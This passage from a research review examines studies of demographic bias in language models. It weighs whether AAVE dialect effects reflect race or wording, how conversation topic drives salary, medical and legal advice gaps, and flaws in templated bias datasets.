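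The model's accuracy was 60 percent for the "Black female" style, 70 percent for both White styles and 75 percent for the "Black male" style. Zhong and colleagues treat the low score for Black women as bias but give no confidence intervals. All four figures are multiples of 5 percentage points, as they would be with a sample of only 20 questions.

The paper's own example also suggests that some of the errors may come from missing facts rather than style. The "Black female" rewrite begins "Hey girl" and contains the word "edumacation". Llama followed it with a refusal that criticized the stereotyping, and the refusal stayed in the prompt that OpenThinker received. As printed, this prompt also leaves out the person's job, education and working hours, which the "White male" version keeps. Their absence may explain OpenThinker's wrong answer, which the paper attributes to style.

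Zhong and colleagues did not compare the rewrites with anything that Black women had written, so the experiment measures how one model responds to another model's stereotype. Real users' writing is probably much less distinctive, as Kimi K2.6's poor guesses from PRISM conversations suggest. The same concern applies less strongly to the medical studies. A model also wrote their messages, but the studies relied on earlier research to link hesitant and colourful language to women and anxious patients.

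Zhong and colleagues also tested whether neutral rewording would reduce the differences between groups, using prompts that begin descriptions of people. They sorted the replies into four clusters by meaning and compared how each group's replies were spread across them. After the rewording, the largest difference between two groups fell from 0.28 to 0.22 on their divergence score, where 0 means identical spreads.

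How much of that fall came from removing group style depends on what the neutral condition was. The main text describes a separate step that removes demographic cues from the rewrites. The appendix instead describes a changed instruction, which has Llama rewrite each question as if "another person" had asked it. If all four groups' rewrites came from that instruction, they could differ only by chance or because the original prompts differed. A score of 0.22 would then be roughly what the method produces without any group style, and most of the original 0.28 might not reflect style.

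A stated identity is easier to remove than a style. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model delete phrases such as "I am Asian" from questions when they were irrelevant to the answer. Across Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 8B, this reduced the variation in performance between 18 stated identities by 77 percent on average. A large reduction is unsurprising because the questions are almost identical without the labels. A request in AAVE contains no such label, so this method would leave its wording unchanged.

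## Is a dialect effect a response to race or to wording?

Names, stated identities and earlier conversations can signal a user's group without changing the question. Dialect signals the group through the wording of the question itself, so strengthening the signal with more dialect features changes the wording further, and the original wording can't be restored without losing the signal. In the additive model, $S$ and the $D_k$ terms therefore tend to rise and fall together, and a comparison between two dialects can't show whether the signal or the wording changed the answer.

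AAVE, which some researchers call African American English, has over 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Its grammar is consistent and has its own rules. In "he be working", for example, "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means he usually works, not that he is working now. "Ain't nobody" is an example of *negative concord*, the use of two negatives where Standard American English allows one. As Tonneau and colleagues note, not all Black Americans speak AAVE, and not all AAVE speakers are Black. AAVE also varies with region and formality, so a model could respond to grammar, regional features or formality without inferring race.

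### Judging people by matched texts

The founding study is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024). They adapted the *matched guise* technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. In their version, a model reads a short text and describes its author by adding an adjective to a sentence such as "a person who says [text] tends to be". They used 2,019 AAVE tweets with SAE translations, plus a second set of AAVE and SAE tweets that did not match in meaning. They tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

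The models linked AAVE with adjectives such as "lazy" and "ignorant", and with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they chose conviction for 68.7 percent of AAVE texts and 62.1 percent of SAE texts. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of AAVE texts and 22.8 percent of SAE texts. GPT-4 chose death less often, but still more often for AAVE (10.5 percent) than for SAE (6.2 percent).

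When the researchers asked GPT-4 about Black people directly, its five strongest associations were all positive, including "intelligent" and "ambitious", whereas its five strongest associations with AAVE were all negative. If the models reacted to AAVE only because they inferred that the author was Black, one might expect the two lists to match. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which they say makes models respond more carefully when a group is named, as the ImplicitBBQ results also suggest, but leaves their associations with dialect in place. GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, did describe Black people more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3 when asked directly, with no significant change in its associations with AAVE. But the same pattern would appear if the models had been reacting to wording all along, so it does not show whether the dialect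 effect is a response to race or to wording.

Two tweets matched for meaning share a topic but can differ in formality. In one pair, "cus" becomes "because" and "feelin" disappears. Informal writers of any race use spellings like these.

### What the controls rule out

The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes the controls in full. The controls use a score called stereotype strength, which measures how much more strongly a model associates stereotypes from a 1933 survey about Black Americans with an altered text than with its SAE version. A score of zero means no difference. The comparisons below cover only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

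| Material | AAVE version | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.029 | Appalachian English: 0.015 |
| Short stories | 0.029 | Indian English: 0.006 (not significant) |
| Tweets | 0.097 | SAE with random errors: 0.048 |
| Phrases about the near future | "finna": 0.070 | Southern "fixin to": 0.033 |

Appalachian and Indian English scored lower than AAVE on average, whereas a general bias against dialects should have produced similar scores for all three. In RoBERTa, though, Indian English came close to AAVE (0.046 against 0.053).

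To test whether any departure from SAE would produce the effect, the researchers added random errors to SAE text. They gave each word a 25 percent chance of alteration, by inserting, deleting or replacing characters or whole words. The altered text was much harder for the models to predict than AAVE, yet they associated it less with the stereotypes. Departure from SAE therefore can't explain the whole effect, but it may explain a good part of it, because in GPT-2 and RoBERTa the scores for random errors were about two thirds of those for AAVE. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that some errors happened to reproduce AAVE features, such as a missing "is". That seems unlikely to explain much of the random-error scores, because any given "is" had only about a 4 percent chance of deletion if the kinds of alteration were equally likely.

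They also tested eight features one at a time in short phrases. All eight scored above zero on average, from 0.111 for habitual "be", which is closely identified with Black speakers, down to 0.013 for a missing verb ending, as in "she sing". An invented error that is not part of AAVE, "he am going", scored −0.005. This contrast is the best evidence that the models had learned something specific about AAVE. But "-in" for "-ing", which is common in informal English generally, scored 0.049, nearly as high as "ain't" at 0.054.

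These controls rule out a general bias against dialects or errors as the full explanation, at least in three models from around 2019. They do not show how much of the effect comes from informality, because none of them used ordinary informal SAE, with slang and casual spelling but no AAVE grammar.

### Dialect in newer models

The gap persists in newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 2,019 pairs to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and incoherence. They rated the AAVE versions more negatively, and the difference grew when they saw both versions together.

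The dialect effect also grew when the prompt named the dialect of each tweet. The label changed no word of the tweets, so the models' associations with the dialect's name must have affected the ratings. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models gave kinder answers when asked about race openly. But the earlier study named a race and this one named a dialect, and calling one variety "standard" and the other "vernacular" may itself suggest a ranking.

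*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. All six tended to prefer an SAE continuation even after text in AAVE, and the preference was strongest with negative concord. A model can do this without inferring anything about the author. Its training data may simply have contained far more SAE.

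That study also checked whether translation errors explained differences between the dialects. A model translated each AAVE tweet into SAE and then back. Gemma 3 assigned the same sentiment to the original tweet and its SAE translation in 84.9 percent of pairs. Agreement was 86.6 percent, with a margin of about 3 points, among tweets that kept the same label after translation back into AAVE and whose back-translations native speakers found natural. Faulty translation therefore explains little of the disagreement, at least for Gemma.

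### Names and dialect in the same audit

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with both names and dialect. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the author of a short text. The table shows the percentage-point difference in the rate of yes answers, averaged over the models.

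| Judgement | Black names minus White names | AAVE minus SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

The paper suggests that developers have trained models not to penalise Black names in hiring, because auditors look for that, while penalties for dialect have gone unnoticed. That may be right, but wording could also explain the difference. Changing the dialect of a text changes its wording, while changing a name does not, and two of these questions ask about the text. A model could judge a casually worded introduction unprofessional regardless of who it thought had written it. The paper argues that nothing in the grammar of AAVE justifies such a judgement. That is a good reason to object to the penalty, but it doesn't show that the model inferred race.

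Other answers help to separate the two explanations. AAVE lowered the rate for "educated speaker" by 68.8 points but the rate for having attended university by only 6.1, so the dialect seems to have hurt the models' ratings of the speech much more than their ratings of the speaker's education. However, the university rate had little room to fall if the models rarely inferred a university education from the SAE texts either. Llama 4 Maverick associated none of the SAE texts with prison but 22 percent of the AAVE ones. Tone alone hardly explains that difference, so the model must have drawn on a stereotype about people who talk this way, though the stereotype could concern class as well as race.

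The dialect results come from 15 pairs of introductions and 20 pairs of angry or frustrated messages. The AAVE versions used nine features, but many White Americans also use several of them, such as "ain't" and "you was". The models also received texts in both dialects in the same batch of ten. Kondapally and colleagues found larger gaps when models received both versions together, so mixing the dialects in a batch may have enlarged these gaps too.

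### Dialect in requests for advice

Tonneau and colleagues' test is closer to ordinary use, because people asking for advice do not usually ask the model to judge them. Its translations were also checked unusually well. The 14,440 AAVE requests are built from 546 separately translated parts, such as a symptom or a question about seeing a doctor. A native speaker reviewed every part for meaning, naturalness and stereotyped additions, and corrected two parts. An automated comparison showed that translation preserved every number. The median ratio of AAVE to SAE length was 1.00, and 90 percent of ratios fell between 0.96 and 1.07.

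These checks make it unlikely that lost information or extra length caused the gaps. However, they can't make the requests equally formal, and some place names became nicknames, such as "Chi-Town" for Chicago. The review also relied on one person's judgement.

OLMo2 7B provides the clearest case of a dialect effect without a racial guess. It never labeled the writer of an AAVE request as Black, yet its dialect gaps were the largest of the three models. The ratios of its average AAVE answer to its average SAE answer were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92. Judging by the range reported for each task, the model advised AAVE users to seek care about 8 percent more often, answered that the law had been broken about 4 percent more often, and recommended salaries about 8 percent lower. A greater tendency to answer yes to casual questions could explain both increases.

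Tonneau and colleagues conclude that a cue can change answers through its linguistic form alone. If we take OLMo2's guesses at face value, $S$ is zero and the whole gap comes from wording and the remainder. But OLMo2 often failed to name a race even when the prompt stated it outright, so its failure to name one for AAVE is weak evidence that it associates the dialect with no group. Even GPT-2, a much smaller model, had such associations. The case does show that a model can treat AAVE differently even when it does not call the writer Black.

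Llama 3.1 8B guessed that the user was Black for about one in seven AAVE requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for about one in ten. This limits how much of a dialect effect such guesses can explain. If Llama's average answer shifted by 3 percentage points only because it took some users to be Black, its answers to those users would have to shift by about 20 points on average.

### A regression on the dialect prompts alone

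To separate the effect of race from that of wording, Tonneau and colleagues ran a regression on only the AAVE prompts, relating each answer to the model's guess about the user's race and to the reading grade of the request. Healthcare and legal figures are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Model and task | Guess of Black instead of White | One extra reading grade |
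|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, healthcare | +6.1* | −10.0* |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 0.0 | +4.3* |
| Llama 3.1 8B, salary | −$11,057* | −$1,257* |
| GPT-5.2, healthcare | −2.4 | −4.5* |
| GPT-5.2, legal | +3.0 | +7.3* |
| GPT-5.2, salary | +$6,214* | −$1,954* |
| OLMo2 7B, healthcare | Not estimable | −2.2* |
| OLMo2 7B, legal | Not estimable | −1.1* |
| OLMo2 7B, salary | Not estimable | −$771 |

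Reading grade is significant in eight of the nine rows, and the racial guess is significant in three of the six rows where it can be estimated. Tonneau and colleagues take this to mean that the dialect effect is partly a response to wording and partly a response to race.

The regression can't establish that, because it contains no SAE prompts. Each request has only one AAVE version, so the regression compares different requests, such as those of a cashier and an engineer who both write in AAVE. Llama's figure of −$11,057 probably reflects it guessing Black more often for badly paid jobs. In the pooled regressions, which compare versions of the same request, the corresponding figure is +$427. Reading grade has the same problem, since a symptom with a long name raises the grade and may also be more serious. A more informative analysis would subtract the SAE answer from the AAVE answer for each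 request, then check whether the difference is larger where the model guessed Black.

### Standard English as the White comparison

In Tonneau and colleagues' dialect test, the White arm is written in Standard American English, which people of every race write. The result might therefore reflect a difference between marked and unmarked text rather than between Black and White users. Using a White dialect instead would introduce differences in region or class.

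They reply that SAE works as a White cue in practice. Llama and OLMo2 guessed White for nearly all uncued requests, and AAVE moved guesses away from that default more than any other implicit cue did. The reply fits Llama best. AAVE never led OLMo2 to guess Black, so any move away from White could only have been to "Unknown". GPT-5.2 already answered "Unknown" for uncued requests, and it recognised the Rosenman list's Black names far more often than it recognised AAVE. Even for Llama, a White default makes SAE a reasonable comparison for race but doesn't remove the differences in wording.

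### Comparing dialect with stated identity

Comparing dialect with a plain statement of race might isolate the role of wording. Haq and Saldías (2026) made this comparison in *Dialect vs Demographics*, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models completed 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user stated that they were Black, White or Singaporean. In others, the instruction was in AAVE, Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) or SAE.

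The two kinds of prompt differ in much more than how they signal identity. Haq and Saldías say they held gender and occupation constant, but only the stated-identity prompts mention that the user is a man and a sales executive. The AAVE instruction is also much chattier than the SAE one and asks for a quick answer. The sentence to complete is in standard English even when the instruction is in AAVE. Every AAVE prompt uses the same instruction, so adding more sentence openings can't average out the effects of its particular wording.

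The study used a similarity score called BERTScore to measure how closely each completion matched the Wikipedia text. When identity was stated, completions for Black users scored 0.008 lower than those for White users, and completions for Singaporean users scored 0.010 lower. When dialect signaled identity instead, completions for AAVE scored 0.003 below the SAE control, and those for Singlish scored 0.007 above it. Haq and Saldías conclude that users get better completions by writing in a group's dialect than by stating that they belong to the group.

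Averaged over all groups, prompts without a stated identity scored about 0.015 higher than those with one. That average includes the plain SAE control, so dialect can't be the whole reason. The missing biography is an obvious possible cause. For example, one completion for a Black sales executive ended by wishing him luck with his sales work, which makes a text less like Wikipedia. AAVE instructions did slightly worse than SAE instructions, and that comparison has the fewest other differences between prompts. Gemma also refused less often with dialect instructions than with stated identities, but the missing biography and other differences between those prompts affect that result too.

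### Confounder or part of what a speaker brings?

Dialect wording is a confounder for researchers who want to measure the effect of the inferred group. No translation can remove it, because taking the AAVE wording out of a request turns it into an SAE request. A comparison with informal SAE would at least show how much of the gap comes from casual style, but neither Tonneau and colleagues nor the 19-model audit included one.

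For a researcher studying how the model serves people who write in AAVE, the effect of wording is part of the result. Someone whom OLMo2 advises to ask for 8 percent less is equally disadvantaged whether or not the model guessed their race. Translating every request into SAE before the model sees it might close the gap, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects that this erases the dialect instead of removing the bias against it.

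Race and wording are also harder to separate than the additive model implies. Hofmann and colleagues argue that models absorb prejudice against AAVE from web text, including parodies of Black speakers. A model could then penalise "she be working" because of how people have written about those who say it, without inferring anyone's race when it answers. In the equation, this is an effect of wording, although its origin is racial. A dialect gap can therefore be evidence of racial bias in a broad sense even where it is poor evidence that the model inferred race.

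The dialect effect differs from the gap between Black and White users, which also depends on how often each group writes in AAVE. Suppose a model recommends 8 percent less for requests in AAVE, and one in ten requests from Black users is in AAVE. Dialect would then lower the average recommendation to Black users by 0.8 percent. None of these studies measured how often people write to chatbots in AAVE, or how many AAVE features they use. The number of features matters because Hofmann and colleagues found that sentences with at least three evoked stereotypes more than twice as strongly as sentences with one (0.069 against 0.029).

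Hofmann and colleagues included tweets that did not match in meaning because real speakers also choose what to write about. The models convicted AAVE speakers more often than SAE speakers, by 8.5 percentage points with matched tweets and 2.7 points with unmatched ones. The gap in death sentences grew instead, from 3.0 points with matched tweets to 8.5 with unmatched ones.

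## How much of the difference comes from what users talk about?

People ask chatbots about different things, besides phrasing their requests differently. A model may suggest a higher salary to someone who has just been discussing luxury hotels than to someone who has been asking about credit card debt. Studies that use real conversations as cues measure the effects of topic and phrasing together.

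### Advice after a real conversation

Kearney and colleagues placed each of the 8,011 PRISM conversations before every one of their advice questions, as if the user had gone on to ask it. They tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. For yes-or-no questions, they recorded the model's probability of "yes" relative to "no", which captures shifts too small to change the answer.

They first tested each question separately. In some domains, replies to Black and White users, or to women and men, differed significantly on more than half of the questions, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. They then pooled the questions in each domain to see whether the differences had a consistent direction.

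| Domain | Consistent differences |
|---|---|
| Salary | Both models recommended less to non-White users than to White users. Llama recommended more to women than to men. |
| Medical | Both tended to send non-White users to a doctor more often than White users, except users of mixed ethnicity. |
| Legal | Llama gave women and non-binary people more favourable answers than men. Qwen gave Black users more favourable answers than White users. |
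| Government benefits | Both told women and non-binary people less often than men that they qualified. |
| Politically charged facts | Both gave more liberal answers to women, non-binary people and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones to Black users. |

Older users got lower salary recommendations, more conservative answers and less advice to see a doctor. The largest salary gap was just over $400.

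These regressions adjusted for the type of conversation (free choice, values or controversy) and usually for other demographics, such as age and gender, but not for topic, length, tone or reading level. Kearney and colleagues also kept conversations in which users might have stated their identity, because real users sometimes do.

The pooled results are probably less certain than they look. Each conversation supplied about 100 answers per domain, but the regression had no term for the individual conversation. If a chat about job hunting lowers all 100 salary figures, the analysis counts that one effect as 100 separate pieces of evidence.

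### Small gaps between groups, large ones between conversations

Neplenbroek and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, using both PRISM and Community Alignment. They gave each conversation one score per domain by averaging the replies to 50 questions in that domain, then averaged the scores across each participant's conversations. Of 240 comparisons between demographic groups, 108 were significant after correction.

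The gaps between groups were small. Where salaries differed significantly, the difference between the two most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. For yes-or-no questions, the average gap ranged from 0.75 percentage points in legal advice to 2.5 points in advice on benefits. The largest gap was 4.9 points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50. Individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000 or 50 percentage points.

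That contrast is somewhat unfair because it compares group averages with the extremes among conversations. Gemma's average salary recommendation differed by about $1,700 between two typical PRISM conversations on different topics, which is about five times the average gap between groups.

Variation on this scale is a problem for studies that use few conversations. If recommendations vary as much as Gemma's and roughly follow a bell curve, the gap between two groups of 50 conversations, as in Tonneau and colleagues' study, has a standard deviation of about $300 from chance alone. With five conversations per group, it is about $940. Weeber and colleagues used five for each gender, race or age group and acknowledge that they did not control what the conversations were about. Some of the nine significant differences they found with real conversations may therefore reflect which conversations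 they picked.

### Which features predict the advice

Neplenbroek and colleagues used a regression with hundreds of predictors to find out what drives the variation between conversations. The predictors included the user's demographics, the conversation's topic, 27 emotions, sentiment, politeness, reading ease, length, and how concrete the words were. They also included word counts from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as pronouns and social language. The researchers measured the text features separately for the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

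An ordinary regression with so many overlapping predictors tends to fit noise. They used *ElasticNet*, which chooses the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j |\beta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The first sum is the prediction error, where $y_i$ is the average advice after conversation $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the regression's prediction. The other two sums are penalties. One sets the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero, and the other spreads weight across predictors that vary together. The researchers set the strength of the penalties, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, by testing predictions on participants left out of the fitting. The penalties deliberately make the coefficients too small, so the coefficients are better for identifying which features predict the advice than for estimating how much each one changes it.

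The table gives the largest salary coefficient of each kind, in dollars.

| Conversations and model | Topic | Demographics | Any other text feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment, Gemma 3 12B | 4,612 | 96 | 307 |
| Community Alignment, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,221 | 85 | 728 |
| Community Alignment, Qwen3.6 27B | 2,740 | 76 | 296 |
| PRISM, Gemma 3 12B | 733 | 212 | 394 |
| PRISM, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,448 | 117 | 347 |
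| PRISM, Qwen3.6 27B | 67 | 54 | 103 |

Topic matters most in every row except the last, Qwen's answers to political questions after PRISM conversations, where all the topic coefficients were zero.

The table also exaggerates topic's lead over the other text features. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe all the coefficients as standardised, meaning that each gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change. The topic figures can't be on that scale. No preset opener began more than 233 conversations, so a standardised coefficient of $4,221 would mean that one topic moved the average salary by about $40,000, twice the largest difference between any two conversations. The topic figures are more likely the full effect of having that topic. The comparison between topic and demographics is probably fairer, because the demographic predictors are also mostly categories.

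For Community Alignment, the regression explained 77.5 percent of the variance between conversations in Llama's average salary recommendation across 50 jobs. All the predictors contributed to this figure. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budget travel or job hunting.

In these examples, the topic is hard to separate from what it suggests about the user. A request for luxury hotels suggests the user is well off, and job hunting may suggest the user is unemployed. Llama could be responding to either inference without guessing anyone's race or gender. Other associations have no obvious explanation, such as more frequent advice to see a doctor after a conversation about pets.

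The effect of topic on legal advice also varied by model. Conversations about abortion predicted more favourable legal answers from Gemma and less favourable ones from Qwen. Such opposite effects may help explain why Kearney and colleagues' two models tended to favour the same groups in medical and political answers but opposite groups in legal ones (a correlation of −0.52).

### Comparing pairs of users

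Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared topic and group without a regression. They measured how much the model's advice differed between pairs of PRISM users, then compared pairs by whether the two users belonged to the same group and whether they had discussed the same topic. The table shows the average difference in Gemma's recommended salaries, with all demographic categories combined.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
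|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Talking about different topics adds $184 to the difference between the responses two users get if they are from the same group, and $173 if they are from different groups. Being from different groups adds only $14 if the users talk about the same topic, and $3 if they talk about different topics.

Most of the difference between conversations remains even when both group and topic match. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, topic accounts for about a fifth of the variance between conversations with the same label, since $1 - (1{,}494/1{,}678)^2 \approx 0.21$. The rest comes from other differences between those conversations.

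The comparison is also a poor test for group gaps because it ignores which user got the higher figure. A $360 gap between two groups would widen the difference for some pairs and narrow it for others, so the average difference would rise only from $1,494 to about $1,522. The $14 increase is therefore compatible with a gap of about $250 between the groups.

### How much of the group association topic explains

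Neplenbroek and colleagues then refitted every regression without the topic labels. For each combination of model, domain and conversation collection, they took the median change in the coefficients across the demographic features. Averaged over the combinations, including topic reduced the demographic coefficients by 14.42 percent, which would lower a coefficient of $100 to about $86.

Most of the association between demographics and advice therefore remained after they added the topic labels. Some of it may come from topic. The LIWC word counts also reflect what a conversation is about, and they were in the regression both with and without the labels, so the comparison shows only what the labels add to the word counts. The rest could come from differences within a topic, unmeasured aspects of wording, or slight inferences about the user's group. Kimi K2.6's poor guesses and the weak probe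 results make strong inferences unlikely, but they don't rule out slight ones.

The change ranged from a 40 percent fall for Gemma's legal advice to a 12 percent rise for Llama's salary advice, both after Community Alignment conversations. In the Llama case, the regression explained 77.5 percent of the variance. These two results are compatible because when the groups raise a topic equally often, its effects cancel out of the gap.

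### Who talks about what

Demographic groups in PRISM raised some topics at different rates. Kirk and colleagues used software to sort 70 percent of the opening prompts into 22 clusters of similar text. They estimated how much more or less often each group raised each topic than a reference group did. After they adjusted for conversation type, 11 percent of these differences were significant at the 1 percent level, about 11 times as many as chance would produce.

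The groups still overlapped a lot in what they talked about. When Kirk and colleagues looked at smaller sets of closely related prompts, 84 percent of the sets were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them.

The table shows the topic differences that Neplenbroek and colleagues found in PRISM, along with the advice that tended to be associated with each topic in their regressions. Some of these associations did not appear in every model.

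| Topic | Who raised it more often | Advice that tended to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Job search | Younger users | Lower salaries; more often told that they qualify for benefits |
| Gender and LGBTQ+ identity | Women and non-binary people | More liberal answers |
| Immigration policy | People in Europe and the Americas | More conservative answers; less often told that they qualify for benefits |
| Animals and pets | Women and non-binary people; people in Europe and the Americas | More conservative answers; more often told to see a doctor |
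| Managing relationships | People in Africa; White and older users raised it less | Less often told to see a doctor |

Topic can mediate the difference between groups. Younger people talk about job hunting more, and job hunting lowers the recommended salary, so younger people get lower recommendations even if the model never considers their age. If job hunting lowers a recommendation by $1,400 and makes up 8 percent of younger users' conversations and 4 percent of older users', the 4-point difference adds 4 percent of $1,400, or $56, to the gap in the additive model, so a topic with a large effect can produce a small gap between groups.

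Neplenbroek and colleagues matched topics to group gaps after seeing both, so some matches would turn up by chance. Some effects in the table also oppose each other. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender identity, which predicts liberal answers, but also more about pets, which predicts conservative ones.

The two studies also disagree about age. Neplenbroek and colleagues found slightly lower salary recommendations for younger users and attribute this partly to talk of job hunting. Kearney and colleagues found lower recommendations for older users, using the same PRISM conversations but different models. Talk of job hunting can't explain both results unless its effect reverses between models or something else outweighs it.

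Another experiment fits the view that the salary gaps do not depend on the model identifying the user's group. Neplenbroek and colleagues told Llama and Qwen to consider possible biases from inferred or stated user characteristics and to give fair advice. For political questions after PRISM conversations, the number of significant group differences fell from 13 to 1. For salaries, it stayed at 12, and the average gap went from $337 to $339. If a model doesn't connect a conversation about job hunting with any group, the instruction gives it nothing to correct. But the models may simply have failed to follow the instruction, so this is weak evidence.

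### Assigned and freely chosen topics

Neplenbroek and colleagues describe Community Alignment's preset opening messages as randomly assigned, so groups that received them should differ in topic only by chance, at least in the first message. Comparing these conversations with those in PRISM, where participants chose what to discuss, should show how much topic choice matters.

The number of significant gaps is consistent with topic choice contributing to them. For the four attributes recorded in both collections (age, gender, ethnicity and education), 29 of 60 comparisons were significant in PRISM and 17 of 60 in Community Alignment. Gaps should have been easier to detect in Community Alignment, which has about 22 English conversations per person, compared with about 6 in PRISM. However, its participants come only from India and the United States, so the samples differ in more than topic choice.

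The demographic coefficients show the opposite pattern. If topic is a proxy for group because groups choose different topics, adding topic labels should reduce the coefficients more in PRISM. They fell by about 7 percent on average in PRISM and by about 20 percent in Community Alignment. The larger fall may be because Community Alignment's 560 openers describe conversations more precisely than PRISM's 22 clusters do, but the openers were assigned at random, so they can account only for chance differences between groups. Part of the fall may instead come from the method, because adding hundreds of predictors can change the best penalty and shrink every other coefficient. The 14.42 percent figure is therefore not a clean measure of how far topic is a proxy for group.

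The preset openers also leave out the subjects on which groups might differ most. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write these openers and told it to avoid politics, civil rights, and physical and mental health. When participants wrote their own openers, the researchers asked them to raise something that represented their values, such as religion, family or politics.

### From paid conversations to ordinary use

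PRISM gave similar instructions for about 60 percent of its conversations, and Kirk and colleagues found that the instructions strongly affected what people discussed. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour, and Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90. People paid to talk to a chatbot for research may be less likely to bring up their own debts or illnesses.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, avoided some of these problems by collecting conversations people had already had for their own purposes. They paid 1,252 crowdworkers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Personal matters made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. Health and wellness stood out in India and Brazil, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. The dataset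 records age and gender but not race, so it can't show whether Black and White Americans raise different topics.

The study also shows that a broad topic label can hide differences in what users ask about. One of OpenAI's topic categories, "Practical Guidance", covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice. If one group asked mostly about symptoms and another mostly about religion, a regression using that label would treat their conversations as the same topic and attribute the resulting difference in advice to the groups themselves. PRISM's clusters have the same weakness, since "Job Search" could include both a laid-off cashier and an executive weighing two offers. The clusters are also based only on the opening prompt, so they miss any later change of subject.

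Finally, the researchers paired the conversations with the questions themselves. In one pairing, a user who has been asking about the Uffizi Gallery in Florence then asks whether a landlord in Alabama can make tenants give up the right to sue. In ordinary use, a salary question is more likely to follow a conversation about work, where the user may already have mentioned their current pay. Topic could have a larger effect in that case, and some of the effect would be justified. Other users would ask the salary question in a new chat, where the earlier topic would have no effect unless the chatbot had stored something about it.

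## Which experimental designs separate identity from wording?

A dataset designed to vary only a person's demographics can still vary in many other ways. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 70 scenarios, each ending in a yes-or-no decision about someone, such as whether to approve a loan. The model then wrote out each scenario for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, producing 9,450 prompts. Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes for women and non-binary people than for men, and for people of other races than for white people. It was less likely to answer yes for people over 60.

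Human raters gave a sample of the questions an average quality score of 4.76 out of 5. But they scored each question on its own, and the most damaging faults show up only when someone compares the versions. Christian and Mazor (2026) made that comparison in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. An unfilled "a(n)", as in "a(n) 40-year-old", remained in 27 percent of prompts about men, 33 percent of those about women and 47 percent of those about non-binary people. Pronouns changed partway through more than a fifth of the male and female prompts, but almost none of the non-binary ones. In a scenario about military recruits, a 60-year-old Hispanic woman was "young", a white man of the same age was "old" and a Black man of that age was "elderly".

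Christian and Mazor also deleted the race word from every prompt and checked whether the five racial versions then matched. The versions still differed in 91 percent of the 1,890 sets.

Random typing errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but descriptions that differ by race can shift the measured gap in one direction. The prompts described the 30-year-old Black, Asian and Hispanic male recruits as "young" and the white one as "not young". A model that prefers young recruits would favour the Black man over the white man without responding to race, and the result would resemble the pattern Tamkin and colleagues reported. Christian and Mazor did not rerun Claude 2.0 on corrected prompts, so nobody knows how much of its measured bias came from faults in the prompts.

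### One template for every group

To repair the dataset, Christian and Mazor dropped five scenarios, including one in which "yes" meant permanently suspending the person's account. For each of the other 65, they wrote a single text with slots for race, gender, pronouns and verb forms. A program filled the slots for four races and two genders, producing 520 prompts, one for each combination of scenario, race and gender. Another 65 prompts leave out race and gender and refer to the person as "they".

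Bias remained in both models tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. Both favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women. Adding race and gender also moved individual answers by an average distance of 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1 on a log-odds scale, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of yes to about 79 and 98 percent respectively. These distances measure the change from a version without race and gender, not the gap between groups. That version lacks two words and uses "they", so part of the distance may be a response to wording or to the mention of any identity.

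Telling a model to disregard race does not have the same effect as removing race from the prompt. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender, the average distance between its responses and those it gave with race and gender removed rose from 3.85 to 4.64. When they asked what it would have decided without knowing race and gender, the distance rose to 9.24.

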